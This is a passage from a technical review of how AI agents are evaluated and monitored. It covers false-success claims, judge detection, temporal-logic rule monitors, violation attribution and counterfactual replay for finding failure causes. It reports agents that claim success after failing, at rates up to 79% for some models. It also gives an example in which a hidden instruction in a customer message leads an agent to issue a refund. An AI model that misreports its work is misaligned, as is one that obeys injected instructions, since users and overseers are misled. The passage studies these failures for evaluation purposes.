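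Advani collected 9,876 runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, by eight models from late 2025 and early 2026. Of these, 1,730 failed the benchmark's database comparison. He used text patterns in the closing messages to sort the failures into 616 false successes, which claimed success with wording such as "successfully" or "has been"; 753 honest failures, which admitted failure with wording such as "I cannot"; and 361 ambiguous cases. False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail. By model, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, whose written reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked instead of checks that it had.

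In the telecom tasks, only 3% of failures were false successes. The simulated customer in these tasks can also act on the system and see its state. Advani suggests that this makes false claims easier to expose, but treats the explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on one domain with 15 false successes.

The labels can be mistaken because a failed database comparison shows only that something in the final state was wrong, not that the claim in the closing message was false. An agent that cancelled the right order but then changed the wrong address could truthfully write "your order has been cancelled" and still count as a false success. Such cases are probably a minority, since annotators who saw the whole run agreed with the automatic labels 91.5% of the time in a manual check of 200 failures.

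The second data set doesn't rely on text patterns. In AppWorld, some agents write "success" or "fail" in a database field when they finish, and the benchmark's unit tests show whether they are right. Among 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, 1,425 (75.8%) said "success". This isn't the rate for all of AppWorld, because Advani left out two agent designs that never write "fail" and runs that ended without an entry. The models were also older ones, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

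He then tested whether judges could detect false success. He measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. Across five judge models and several prompts, the best result on τ²-bench was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. No judge scored above 0.65 even when given the full task specification, including the expected actions. On AppWorld, where the judges were given only the sequence of calls and had to tell false successes from honest failures, the best result was 0.54.

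The agent's own words seem to contribute to judges' errors. Among failed runs, judges rated those with confident closing language as more complete than those in which the agent admitted failure. However, four of the five judges date from 2024 or January 2025 and were reading the work of newer models.

These judges received the conversation or the calls, and in one condition the expected actions, but never the actual final state of the database. With a trusted label for "a refund exists for this order", they could have answered the main question directly. So the study is good evidence for consulting the environment when possible, but it doesn't test whether judges use trusted labels well.

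Labels from the environment can also train cheaper detectors for places where nobody can check the state. Advani trained simple word-frequency classifiers on the labelled runs. When he flagged the most suspicious 10% of τ²-bench runs for human review, such a classifier found 72% of the false successes, against 13% for the best judge, though half its flags were false alarms. It also needed labels from each new domain, since a classifier trained on airline tasks and tested on retail, or the reverse, reached an AUROC of only about 0.69. The agent's wording can still mislead it. When Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures in a confident style, the classifier changed its assessment of ten, whereas a database comparison would have given the same result for all 50.

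### Two ways of scoring without a judge

Flynt scores agents that answer questions from company records. The evaluator, GroundEval, works from a contract that specifies where the agent must look, which documents a given person's role can open, and what existed on a given date. A program drafts the contract from an observed run of the agent, and a person corrects it. GroundEval compares the recorded tool calls with the contract and scores the answer and the path to it separately. As evidence, it lists which required documents the agent fetched or missed and how many times the agent opened something off limits. Frequent violations reduce the combined score sharply. For example, a violation rate of one half cuts it to a quarter.

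In Flynt's main example, an agent (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) was asked whether a certain page had been created in Confluence, a company wiki. The agent said no without ever fetching the page, which existed. GroundEval scored the answer 0.000 and the path 0.273, for a combined score of 0.191. Two language-model judges, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, scored the response 0.90 and 0.85.

The contrast is striking but not quite fair. The judges received only the question and the agent's prose, without the tool calls or the correct answer, so they could not check what the agent said. The agent's answer was also wrong, so an ordinary answer key would have caught it. Flynt argues that agents can give correct answers from evidence they had no right to use, but in all three of his worked examples the agent answered incorrectly.

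The contract also sets how the facts are interpreted. In another example, the question was whether an HR employee could have known about a design discussion. The agent said yes, since she had attended a meeting with the people involved. Under the contract, the answer was no, because her role didn't give her access to meeting transcripts. GroundEval will give that verdict every time, but it's debatable whether being unable to open a transcript means that someone couldn't have known.

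In the overall results, the agent's average score on questions about whether something had happened was 0.359 with access to the records and 0.487 without. On questions about cause and effect, the scores were 0.063 and 0.220. Flynt doesn't explain why access to the evidence should make answers worse. The test used 96 questions and a single model, so the cause could be a weakness of the agent, but it could also be a fault in the questions or the contracts.

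Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, stay closer to the monitors of the previous section. They write rules in a first-order version of LTL over recorded tool calls and give each rule a weight. The compliance score is

C = 1 − (total weight of violated rules) / (total weight of all rules)

The evidence is a list of which rules the run passed and which it failed. For the refund case, an evaluator might give a weight of 4 to "the identity check comes before payment", 3 to "there is exactly one refund" and 1 to "the amount is correct". The violating run breaks only the ordering rule, so its score is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. Someone who saw only the score might not realise that the agent had paid before verifying the recipient's identity, so it helps to read the list as well.

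Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of procedure built from simple arithmetic tools. Models often got the answer right without following the procedure correctly, or the reverse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94% of the answers right but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance score (0.87 against 0.74) but got 43% of the answers right. An evaluator who looked only at final answers would miss the procedural failures. However, a program derived the rules from one reference solution per task, so an agent could lose points for using a different order even where the order didn't affect the result. Elkoussy and Perez note that some violations came from making calls in parallel that the procedure listed one after another.

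In a separate experiment, Elkoussy and Perez checked whether every name, file path and number in an agent's answer had appeared in some tool output, and compared this check with a judge that could read the whole trace. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces, little more than would be expected by chance. The judge called 6.4% of answers grounded and the check 20.9%, and at those rates two unrelated evaluators would agree about 75% of the time. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that passing the check is necessary but not sufficient for the judge to call an answer grounded. Their figures don't fit this well. If the percentages refer to the same traces, both called an answer grounded in only about 2.5% of cases, so most of the answers that the judge accepted had failed the check. Nobody independently established which of them was right, and the check has the known flaw of automatically passing an agent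 that refuses to answer, because it has named nothing.

Both approaches remove the judge's inconsistency, but people still have to write or review the rules. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that domain experts would do this work in real deployments, and that they haven't studied what happens when the experts get a rule wrong.

### Using labels while the agent is running

Labels that arrive during a run let the evaluator intervene before a violation occurs. Alamdari and colleagues sampled what an agent might do over its next three steps and intervened if a violation looked likely. They tried choosing the best of five proposed actions, reminding the agent of the rule, and handing the step to a copy of the model instructed only to obey the rules. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these methods reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. This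 result looks somewhat better than an operator could expect from choosing one method in advance, because it relies on picking the best of the three afterwards.

Elkoussy and Perez blocked tool calls that broke a rule. When the agent received a warning and could insist by repeating the call, compliance rose for five of the seven models and fell slightly for the other two, which had already scored well. When repeated violations ended the run, three models scored lower than with no enforcement, since a stopped agent can't correct its mistakes.

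## Which action does a violation belong to?

A monitor reports each violation with its detection step, the first step at which the labels rule out compliance. The causing action, to which an evaluator attributes the violation, may come earlier. In the refund trace, both fall at step 4, where the agent paid and the monitor reported the violation. Alamdari and colleagues asked the judge for the causing action in their trusted-oracle prompt but didn't define "caused", and the rules in their experiments seem to need more than one definition.

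The detection step is easier to define. It is the first step after which no continuation of the trace can comply.

The action at the step where a violation is detected may not have caused it alone, even though the last chance to comply disappears at that step. A deadline may have run out while the agent was doing something harmless, or the action may be wrong only in combination with an earlier one. The labels can also point to the wrong action if the labeller reads the state at the wrong moment.

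### Before or after the action?

In the truck-delivery puzzle, a loading area must be free when the agent loads a package into it. TRAC calls the labelling function after the agent has acted, so the simplest labeller reports the state that the action produced. By then the package is already in the area. In this example, the agent loads three packages into area a1, the last of them illegally:

| Step | Action | Is a1 free before? | Is a1 free after? |
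|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loads package 1 into a1 | yes | no |
| 2 | Drives to another location | no | no |
| 3 | Unloads package 1 | no | yes |
| 4 | Loads package 2 into a1 | yes | no |
| 5 | Loads package 3 into a1 | no | no |

Let the formula be "always, if the agent loads into a1, then a1 is free". If the labels describe the state before each action, the monitor reports one violation, at step 5. If they describe the state after each action, it reports violations at steps 1, 4 and 5, and would report one for every load into a1 in any trace. The labels are true in both cases, but the second mistakenly pairs each action with the state it produced.

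The evaluator can fix this by defining the proposition as "a1 was free just before this action", or by keeping the after-state labels and rewriting the rule as "always, if the next step loads into a1, then a1 is free now". With the rewritten rule, the evaluator must also add a label for the starting state. Otherwise, no label describes the state before the first action, and the rule misses an illegal load at step 1.

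Reading every proposition before the action would cause the opposite problem. In the science laboratory, the agent may enter only the living room, the kitchen and the hallway. If the labeller takes the agent's location from the state before each action, walking into the bedroom looks legal. The violation is then attributed to the next action, which may be the agent walking back out. The evaluator therefore has to decide, for each proposition, whether to read it before or after the action. A labelling function that receives both the earlier and later states, as in reward machines, allows either choice.

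Alamdari and colleagues told the judge that the oracle's statements described "the true world state" alongside each action, but didn't say whether that was the state before or after the action. A judge that saw "a1 is not free" beside a legal load could have followed the prompt correctly and still wrongly reported a violation. This may be another reason why the labels helped the judges so little, but the paper gives no scores for individual rules, so this is only a guess.

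### An illegal state that lasts

Another truck rule allows packages only in area a1, not in the deeper areas. Suppose the agent loads a package into a2 at step 3 and takes it out at step 11. If the formula forbids the action of loading into a2, the agent breaks it once, at step 3. If the formula forbids the state of having a package in a2, the count depends on the monitor. Basic TRAC reports one violation, at step 3. TRAC with Reset reports eight violations for the same wrong action, one at each step from 3 to 10, because after each reset the next label still shows the package in a2.

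This could have affected the judges' scores, because the ground truth came from TRAC with Reset. If the ground truth contains these eight violations, a judge that follows the attribution instruction reports only the one at step 3. Its precision is 1, its recall is 1/8 and its F1 is about 0.22, although it found the agent's only mistake. The English rule fits both loading and where the packages were, so whether this happened in the experiment depends on which of the two the formulas referred to.

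Stopping at the first violation hides later ones. Zhang, An and colleagues (2023) call this "violation masking" in *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*. In their example, a vehicle's speed must always stay below 10, but it exceeds this limit from time 20 to 35 and again from 40 to 45. A classic monitor reports a violation at 20 and never registers the second episode. A monitor that resets between episodes reports two violations. The paper's new monitor marks each instant as relevant or irrelevant to the violation. With one reading per unit of time, it would mark about twenty instants as relevant.

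Even these marks don't identify an action. They show when the speed was too high, but the driver pressed the accelerator earlier, while the speed was still legal. The monitor would mark those earlier moments as irrelevant.

Counting episodes works for the package in a2, since the eight steps form a single episode, but it undercounts when wrong actions overlap. If the agent had loaded another package into a deeper area at step 5, the eight steps would still form one episode but contain two mistakes. To count the actions, the evaluator can write a separate formula for each area, such as "always, if a2 is empty now, it is empty at the next step". The agent breaks this formula only by putting something into an empty a2, so with resets the monitor reports one violation, however long the package stays there.

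With this formula, an evaluator also avoids blaming the agent for a state it inherited. If somebody else had left a package in a2 before step 1, the state formula would count violations from the first step, before the agent could remove it. An evaluator who thinks the agent should have removed the package needs a separate rule with a deadline.

### Deadlines and omissions

In the cooking game, the agent must cut something within four steps of taking the knife, and must examine any item in the step after taking it. An agent might take the knife at step 2, examine it at step 3, open the fridge at step 4, take a carrot at step 5 and examine the carrot at step 6. The deadline for cutting is step 6, so the monitor reports a violation there, even though the other rule required the agent to examine the carrot at that step.

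The agent broke the knife rule by failing to do something, and an omission has no step of its own. There are at least three candidates for the causing action:

- Taking the knife at step 2 began the obligation, and the rule's wording is that the knife "was taken unnecessarily".
- Taking the carrot at step 5 made it impossible to obey both rules, since the agent takes only one action per step and would have had to examine the carrot and cut something at step 6.
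- Examining the carrot at step 6 used up the last chance to cut.

Step 2 seems the best choice here, because the agent could have fetched the carrot first.

A monitor couldn't detect the conflict at step 5 from the formulas alone, even if the evaluator joined the two rules into one. The logic allows a single label to contain both "examines the carrot" and "cuts something", and the definition of a settled violation counts every sequence of labels as a possible continuation, including sequences the environment could never produce. Similarly, if an agent must send a customer a document by step 9 and deletes the only copy at step 4, the rule stays undecided until step 9. To find out that step 4 made the violation unavoidable, the evaluator must know what the environment allows or rerun the task with a different action.

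Alamdari and colleagues adopt the convention that the judge must report the violation at the deadline, "not earlier". This makes violations easier to count, but it fits poorly with their general instruction to attribute violations to the causing action. A judge that reported the violation at step 2 would be penalised twice, for a false alarm at step 2 and a missed violation at step 6. TRAC's witness partly compensates for the late report. The remaining formula changes at every step from 2 to 6, so the witness includes the step at which the agent took the knife.

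Violations of clock-time deadlines are harder to assign to an action, because the agent may not be doing anything when the time runs out. *What Can Database Query Processing Do for Instance-Spanning Constraints?* (2022) uses the rule that activity B must directly follow activity A within 20 hours. It separates pending violations from permanent ones, where the interval has already passed. In one of its example traces, B happens too late. A monitor that runs only when there is a new log entry might not report this violation until B, and would then attach it to the action that finally did what the rule required. If the log ended without B, the monitor would report nothing. It therefore needs to check the clock as well as the labels.

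Counting from the trigger often makes sense for omissions. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) counts each event that triggers a rule as an "activation". If the rule is that every a must eventually be followed by b, and a log contains two a's with a b only after the first, there is one fulfilment and one violation. The violation ratio, violations divided by activations, is 1/2. This method assigns the violation of the knife rule to step 2. The ratio is also 0 if nothing triggers the rule, so an agent that never touches the knife gets the same ratio as one that takes it ten times and always uses it. The number of activations should therefore appear beside the ratio.

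### Actions that are legal one at a time

Twelve of the 27 truck rules forbid the agent to load a particular package more than once. If it loads package 2 at step 3 and again at step 9, neither load would break the rule alone. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) discusses this kind of rule and notes that an agent can break it only by performing the action a second time, and can't repair the violation afterwards. The second load completes the violation, but the real mistake may be an earlier action that broke no rule. For example, if the agent unloaded the package at the wrong place at step 6, loading it again may have been the only way to deliver it.

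Resets cause a different problem, which is undercounting. In the science laboratory, the agent must not look around twice in a row. An agent that looks around at steps 1, 2 and 3 repeats itself twice, so most readers would count two violations. The rule can be written as "always, if the agent looks around, it does not look around at the next step". With this formula, TRAC with Reset reports a violation at step 2, but the reset discards the fact that the agent looked around there, so it reports nothing at step 3. Likewise, if the agent loaded the same package four times, TRAC with Reset would report violations at the second and fourth loads but not the third.

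Resets can overcount lasting states and undercount repeated actions. If a judge flagged every repetition, each one missing from the ground truth would count as a false alarm. Adding a proposition such as "the agent also looked around at the previous step" prevents the undercount.

Blame is also unclear when two rules conflict, as with the approved refund and the frozen account. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) gives an example in which one rule requires a ticket to be collected after payment, and another forbids a log from containing both a collection and a cancellation. Once the log contains a payment and a cancellation but no collection, nobody can satisfy both rules.

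Which action was wrong depends on which rule should take priority. The example gives priority to the rule against collecting a cancelled ticket, so the cancellation is acceptable and the collection is the mistake. A compensating rule also requires a wrongly collected ticket to be returned. An evaluator with such a rule must decide whether a violation still counts after the agent has made up for it.

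### When does a rule apply?

A reviewer who is looking for the causing action can narrow the search by asking when the rule applied. Brindise and Langbort (2023), in *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules*, developed a method for this. The reviewer chooses a rule, a start step and a later step to ask about. The method evaluates the rule on the finished trace from the start step onwards and returns one of four statuses for the later step:

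- "Active" means that the trace satisfies the rule, any "if" condition in it holds, and the trace from this step on still matters to the result.
- "Satisfied" marks the last step at which the rule is active.
- "Inactive" means that the trace satisfies the rule but the rule is already fulfilled, or nothing triggered it.
- "Violated" means that the trace from the start step onwards breaks the rule.

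In one of their examples, an agent in a muddy yard has the rule "always, if muddy, do not go inside until wiping off". The agent gets muddy at step 2, wipes itself off at step 5 and reaches the door at step 8. The complete rule is active at every step because "always" never ends, so its status isn't informative. The status of the part inside "always" is more useful. Evaluated from step 2, "do not go inside until wiping off" is active from step 2 to step 5, satisfied at step 5 and inactive afterwards.

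The "violated" status has the same weakness. If a rule requires a robot's battery always to be above 10% and the battery is empty at one step, the complete rule counts as violated at every step, so the reviewer again has to look at the inner part. If the agent in the yard had gone inside at step 4 without wiping itself off, the inner part would fail only when evaluated from step 2, where the agent got muddy and the obligation began. A monitor would detect the violation at step 4, where the agent broke that obligation.

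The examples from this section and the refund trace compare as follows:

| Violation | Inner rule fails when evaluated from | Monitor with resets reports it at | Most natural causing action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund without an identity check | step 4 | step 4 | Paying, step 4 |
| Package left in a2 | each step from 3 to 10 | each step from 3 to 10 | Loading it, step 3 |
| Knife taken but not used | step 2 | step 6 | Taking it, step 2 |
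| Package loaded twice | step 3 | step 9 | Loading it again, step 9, or the wrong unloading at step 6 |

The knife violation belongs at the start of its interval, but the double-load violation belongs at the end or somewhere in the middle. So the shape of the formula doesn't determine which action caused a violation, and the evaluator has to choose a convention for each kind of rule.

The method can also reduce the number of rules that a reviewer must consider. Brindise and Langbort give an example with 21 rules and three car trips. On each trip, the car moves to the left lane and slows down. Their queries returned only a few rules per trip, which showed that the car was preparing for a left turn on one trip, entering a construction zone on another and reacting to a dangerously close vehicle on the third. However, both of their examples use invented traces, and the method works only on complete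 traces.

### Conventions to publish

Two auditors with the same trace, true labels and the same English rules can still arrive at different counts. To prevent this, an evaluator should publish the formulas together with these decisions:

- For each proposition, does the labeller read it before or after the action, and what is the label for the starting state?
- Do illegal actions take effect? Alamdari and colleagues told the zero-shot judge to treat every action as done, even if it broke a rule. The labeller then needs to know, for example, whether a1 is free after two loads and one unloading.
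- Is the unit of counting a step, an episode, an activation or a causing action? If the monitor resets, what information does it keep?
- How do overlapping rules add up? Three of the truck rules allow packages only in a1, only in a1 or a2, and only in a1 to a3, so a single load into a4 breaks all three. If the formulas forbid the state and the package stays there for eight steps, TRAC with Reset reports 24 violations.
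- For a deadline, at which step does the monitor report the violation, does the limit count steps or hours, and what happens to obligations that are still open when the log ends?
- For a rule that covers several steps, which action gets the blame? If two rules conflict, which has priority, and does making up for a violation cancel it?
- How closely must a reported violation match the ground truth? If the step must match exactly, a judge that finds a violation but places it one step off makes two errors. Recording the detection step and the causing action separately allows the evaluator to score them separately.

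Publishing a few short traces with the expected answers would also help. For the knife trace, the answer would be one violation, detected at step 6 and attributed to step 2.

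## Can a log alone show what caused a failure?

Two auditors who follow published conventions can agree on which action to blame for a violation, but they may still not know whether a different action would have changed the outcome. Research on failed agents usually defines the cause, or "decisive error", as the earliest step at which replacing the agent's wrong action with a correct one would have turned failure into success. When the failure is a broken rule, the replacement must change the monitor's verdict.

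In the refund trace, the test identifies step 3, where the agent told the customer they were verified but had not run the check. If the agent had run the check there, the payment at step 4 would have complied. Withholding the payment would also have prevented the violation, but the test picks the earlier step.

Even perfectly accurate labels can't confirm that skipping the identity check at step 3 caused the failure, because they cover only the states that occurred. Nobody observed a run in which the agent made the check. An evaluator can either guess from the log how that run would have gone, or restore the situation at step 3 and run the agent again.

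### When no single correction would have helped

Suppose the agent refunds 60 dollars instead of 50 at step 4 and sends the confirmation to the wrong customer at step 6. The checker fails the run if either the amount or the recipient is wrong. Correcting one error leaves the other, so the run still fails, and a test that corrects one error at a time identifies neither as the cause.

This is a standard problem in the theory of actual causality, which deals with what caused one particular outcome rather than what tends to cause outcomes of that kind. The best-known definition, published by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl in 2005, lets the evaluator change other circumstances before applying the test. Here the failure is F = A ∨ B, where A is the wrong amount and B is the wrong confirmation. If the evaluator first sets B to false, F depends on A alone, so A is a cause. By the same reasoning,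 B is a cause too. One restriction on these changes is that the run must still fail if A stays true, so that the change itself doesn't prevent the failure.

Halpern published a stricter version in 2015, which lets the evaluator hold other facts fixed only at their actual values. Under it, neither error alone is a cause, but the two together are, so each is part of a cause.

Holding actual facts fixed also helps when one action prevents another from taking effect. Suppose the agent makes an unauthorised refund at step 4 and repeats the call at step 5, but the payment system rejects the second call as a duplicate. Without the first call, the second would have gone through, so the money would have left the shop anyway. Step 4 therefore doesn't count as a cause under the single-correction test, although that call moved the money. Under Halpern's version, the evaluator can hold fixed the fact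 that the second call paid nothing. Then no money leaves without the first call, so step 4 is a cause and step 5 isn't.

Both definitions require a model of how the events depend on one another. Here, the evaluator has to know that the payment system rejects duplicates and would have accepted the second call if it had been the only one. The log shows the rejection but may not show the reason for it.

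### One culprit per log

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether language models can find the decisive error in a failed run by reading its log. It contains 184 logs of failed runs by multi-agent systems, with 126 from automatically generated systems and 58 from a hand-built one. Human experts read the logs and had to name one agent and one step responsible for each failure. They worked independently, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

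In the original experiments, the best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent that caused the failure and about 14% for naming the step. Finding the agent is easier partly because a log contains only a few agents but often dozens of steps.

Later methods do better. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) found the labelled step in 48% of the automatically generated logs and 34% of the hand-built ones, compared with 39% and 22% for the best prompting method they tried with GPT-4o. They tested on half the logs, including only 29 hand-built ones, so the result on a single hand-built log changes that score by more than three percentage points.

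In a log, the consequences of a mistake can look worse than the mistake itself. In one log, an agent clicked on the wrong link at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page and spent the following steps trying to recover. A reader who scores each step separately may pick one of those later steps as the mistake. To address this, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues compute a suspicion score for each step from a language model's internal representations. They then use the model's attention, a measure of how much it draws on earlier text, to pass some of the suspicion back to earlier steps.

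A high score on a benchmark of this kind can also mean very little. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that always naming the last step as the decisive one is correct 67–96% of the time on existing test suites. The same strategy does little better than chance on failures where a replay can confirm the decisive step.

### How certain are the labels?

The Who&When labels are themselves judgements from reading a log. Its annotators were uncertain about 15–30% of cases and initially disagreed on about 20%, according to Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*. When Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the hand-built logs themselves, they considered the label uncertain in 14. There were three reasons, and some logs had more than one:

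- In nine logs, the system made several attempts at the task, each with its own plan and its own mistakes. One log contained four attempts, the first by scrolling through a page and the second by using a calendar.
- In five logs, two agents shared the fault. In one case, the coordinating agent told a web-browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist. Instead of reporting this, the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated.
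- In seven logs, they found no clear error at the labelled step.

GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the 15 certain cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 44% and 24%. This suggests that poor labels explain part of the models' low accuracy. However, Ma and colleagues began by comparing the models' answers with the labels. If they were more inclined to doubt labels the models disagreed with, the way they sorted the cases would explain some of the gap.

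In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) dropped the requirement that each failure have a single cause. They gave 289 failed logs to three experts, who independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

These figures probably overstate the disagreement about decisive errors. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, and In and colleagues deliberately gave them no guidance on what a correct run should look like. Two experts could agree on the worst mistake and still differ on several minor ones. But the figures show that a benchmark with one label per log leaves out many steps that a competent reader would consider mistakes.

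Next, In and colleagues asked language models to rank the steps, and scored them higher for putting the steps with the most agreement first. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on hand-built systems and 0.79 on automatically generated ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. They conclude that models had seemed bad at this task because of how earlier benchmarks were designed. That may be partly right, but they changed the logs, the models and the scoring together, and a model can beat a random ranking and still rank the steps poorly.

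People can agree closely when the question is narrower. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports a kappa of 0.929 between human annotators who sorted failures on a software engineering benchmark into categories. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. The best automatic judge, which could run code and tests in a sandbox, reached a kappa of 0.833 with the humans. But the sandbox didn't help every model, so an evaluator can't assume that a judge will use it well.

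### Changing one step and running on

Instead of reading the log, an evaluator can test whether a suspected step caused the failure. The evaluator restores the environment and the agent's message history to the moment before that step, changes the step, lets the agent continue, and compares the outcomes. An ordinary log usually isn't enough for this. Ma and colleagues couldn't use the published Who&When logs because messages alone don't contain the state needed to resume a run, so they had to run the tasks again and save a checkpoint at every step.

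Three projects use this idea for different purposes. DoVer (Ma and colleagues) tests a diagnosis by trying a repair. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) measures how much the outcome depends on each decision. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) damages successful runs to produce failures with a known cause.

| Project | What it executes | How its results were checked |
|---|---|---|
| DoVer | Resumes a failed run with an edited plan or instruction, three times per edit | Success or progress of the resumed runs, with no matching rerun of the unedited step |
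| Causal Agent Replay | Keeps the actions before a step, lets the agent decide that step again, and runs on many times | Recovery of the planted cause in small synthetic models |
| *Who&When Pro* | Replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserts one error, and runs on | Change of the final outcome from success to failure |

DoVer counts a diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three resumed runs succeed. It counts a diagnosis as refuted if the agents mostly followed the edited instruction but made little or no progress. Ma and colleagues tested 234 diagnoses across three sets of web tasks. Of these, 49 were validated, 16 partially validated, 46 refuted and 123 inconclusive. Many were inconclusive because the agents couldn't do what the edit required, such as scrolling straight to the bottom of a page.

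Both of DoVer's clear verdicts, "validated" and "refuted", can mislead. A "validated" run might have succeeded on a second try without the edit, and a helpful new instruction may do more than undo one mistake. A "refuted" diagnosis might be correct but incomplete. In the example with the wrong amount and the wrong confirmation, correcting either error alone would leave the run failing, so DoVer could refute two correct diagnoses.

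Canale and Soulis remove the first two problems with a control. They restore the state from before the chosen step, then run the agent from there five times with the proposed action and five times with its original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates. The diagnosing model can change only one action, and the system discards any free text it writes, such as a stated reason, so the model can't pass the agent a plan.

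The control proved necessary. Canale and Soulis started with 78 failures on tasks where the agent had failed at least two of three attempts from scratch, counting the original run. When they replayed the agent's own action, 16 of the 78 succeeded in at least two of five continuations, so they excluded those 16 from their test set. On the remaining 62, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. Any effective repair counts towards their score, even if it is not at the earliest mistake.

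### Resampling a decision

Shah's method resamples the agent's decision at a chosen step and lets the agent continue from there, so nobody has to write a correct action. If failure becomes much less common, the outcome depended on that decision. In his example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, and then makes the payment call. Resampling only the payment call may change nothing, because the agent has already decided to give the refund.

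Resampling a step also resamples everything after it. An irrelevant early step can therefore seem important, because resampling it gives the agent another chance at the step that matters. To avoid this, Shah chooses the latest step with a statistically clear effect, which he calls the point of commitment. Who&When uses the earliest step whose correction would help, so the two rules can select different steps in the same run. In the refund trace, if resampling step 4 would often have led the agent to run the identity check, Shah's rule would select the payment, whereas the Who&When rule would select step 3.

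The method misses consistent mistakes. An agent that misreads the policy the same way every time will make the same decision when it decides again, so the outcome won't change. Forcing a different action would reveal the effect. Shah's system can do that, but somebody has to choose the action.

Shah uses Shapley values to divide responsibility for failures that need two mistakes. A step's Shapley value is its average contribution to the failure over all the orders in which the steps could be added. One of his synthetic tests fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, and his formula for the total effect implies that each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when resampled. If the second mistake is kept, keeping the first instead of resampling it raises the chance of failure from 0.3 to 1, a contribution of 0.70. If the second step is resampled, keeping the first mistake raises the chance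 from 0.09 to 0.30, a contribution of 0.21. The average of these contributions, 0.455, is the Shapley value of each step, and Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45.

This is a sensible division, but it doesn't show whether fixing one mistake is enough. If the corrected steps never go wrong, two mistakes get Shapley values of one half each both when the failure required both of them and when either was sufficient. Fixing one mistake prevents the failure in the first case, but the developer has to fix both in the second. It's also unclear how well the method works on real agents, since Shah checked its accuracy only on synthetic models.

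### Inserting a known error

*Who&When Pro* avoids uncertain labels by inserting the mistakes deliberately. Its 12,326 failed runs come from 26 source benchmarks. *ReCast* (2026), which uses the text-only runs, explains that the builders kept an inserted error only if it turned success into failure. *Who&When Pro* replays the steps before the error exactly. *AgenTracer* also builds labels through replay and inserted faults, but it regenerates the whole run, so the earlier steps may change too and the fault may not be the only difference.

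For runs with an inserted error, the builders know where the error is and have seen a version without it succeed. Their label for the cause is therefore much better supported than one based only on reading the log. It could still be wrong if the agent would sometimes have failed from that point anyway, which evaluators can only learn by continuing the run from there repeatedly without the error. Inserted errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so an evaluator would still need to test a model on natural failures even if it finds inserted errors well.

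### Does a restored copy behave like the original?

All these methods depend on restoring the state correctly. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) found that a restored copy can pass a check that seems strict and still behave differently from the original run.

Researchers used an environment in which tool calls fail at random, with a probability of 5% or 20%. A fixed program replaced the agent so that no language model could add randomness. For each of 24 mid-run states, they saved a snapshot, restored five copies, and compared what happened next. The copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the live run in 9 states at the lower failure rate and 20 at the higher one.

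The cause was the random number generator. A program draws its "random" numbers from a fixed sequence set by a starting value called the seed. Suppose the live run had used 30 numbers by the time of the snapshot. It would continue with the 31st, but a restored copy with the same seed would start again from the first. All five copies made this same error, so they agreed with each other. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position in the sequence, the copies matched the live run in all 24 states at both failure rates. Rebuilding the state by repeating the recorded actions from the start also worked, because it uses up the same random numbers.

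The final grade didn't change in any of these comparisons, so an evaluator who compared only outcomes would have noticed nothing. The unchanged grade is only limited reassurance, because the program retried failed calls up to ten times and a failure usually led to just one extra call. A language model might respond to the same error by changing its plan, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure how often that happens.

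How closely a rerun must match the original run depends on the claim being tested. To show that a particular run would have succeeded if the agent had checked the identity, an evaluator needs the rest of the world to behave as it did in that run. Showing that the agent succeeds more often from that point if it checks the identity takes only a restored state that gives the same chances as the original, and enough repeated runs to estimate them. A comparison between two copies of the same snapshot can be fair even if neither matches the live run, but the evaluator can't be sure the result applies to the failure in the log.

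Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that none of the three projects in the table above reports a measured rate of agreement between restored and original runs. Canale and Soulis avoid most of the problem by using a simulated shop in which every tool is deterministic. They rebuild each state by repeating the recorded actions and check that every observation matches the original byte for byte.

An exact replay may be impossible if the agent runs on somebody else's server. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to a hosted model, and the answers differed in all four comparisons. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls returned the same answer when repeated. The hosted sample is tiny, but the result is a reason to measure repeatability on the system in use.

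### What would have happened without the agent?

So far, the comparison has been between two of the agent's actions. An evaluator may instead want to know what the agent did to the environment, which is harder to determine if other people or programs were also changing it.

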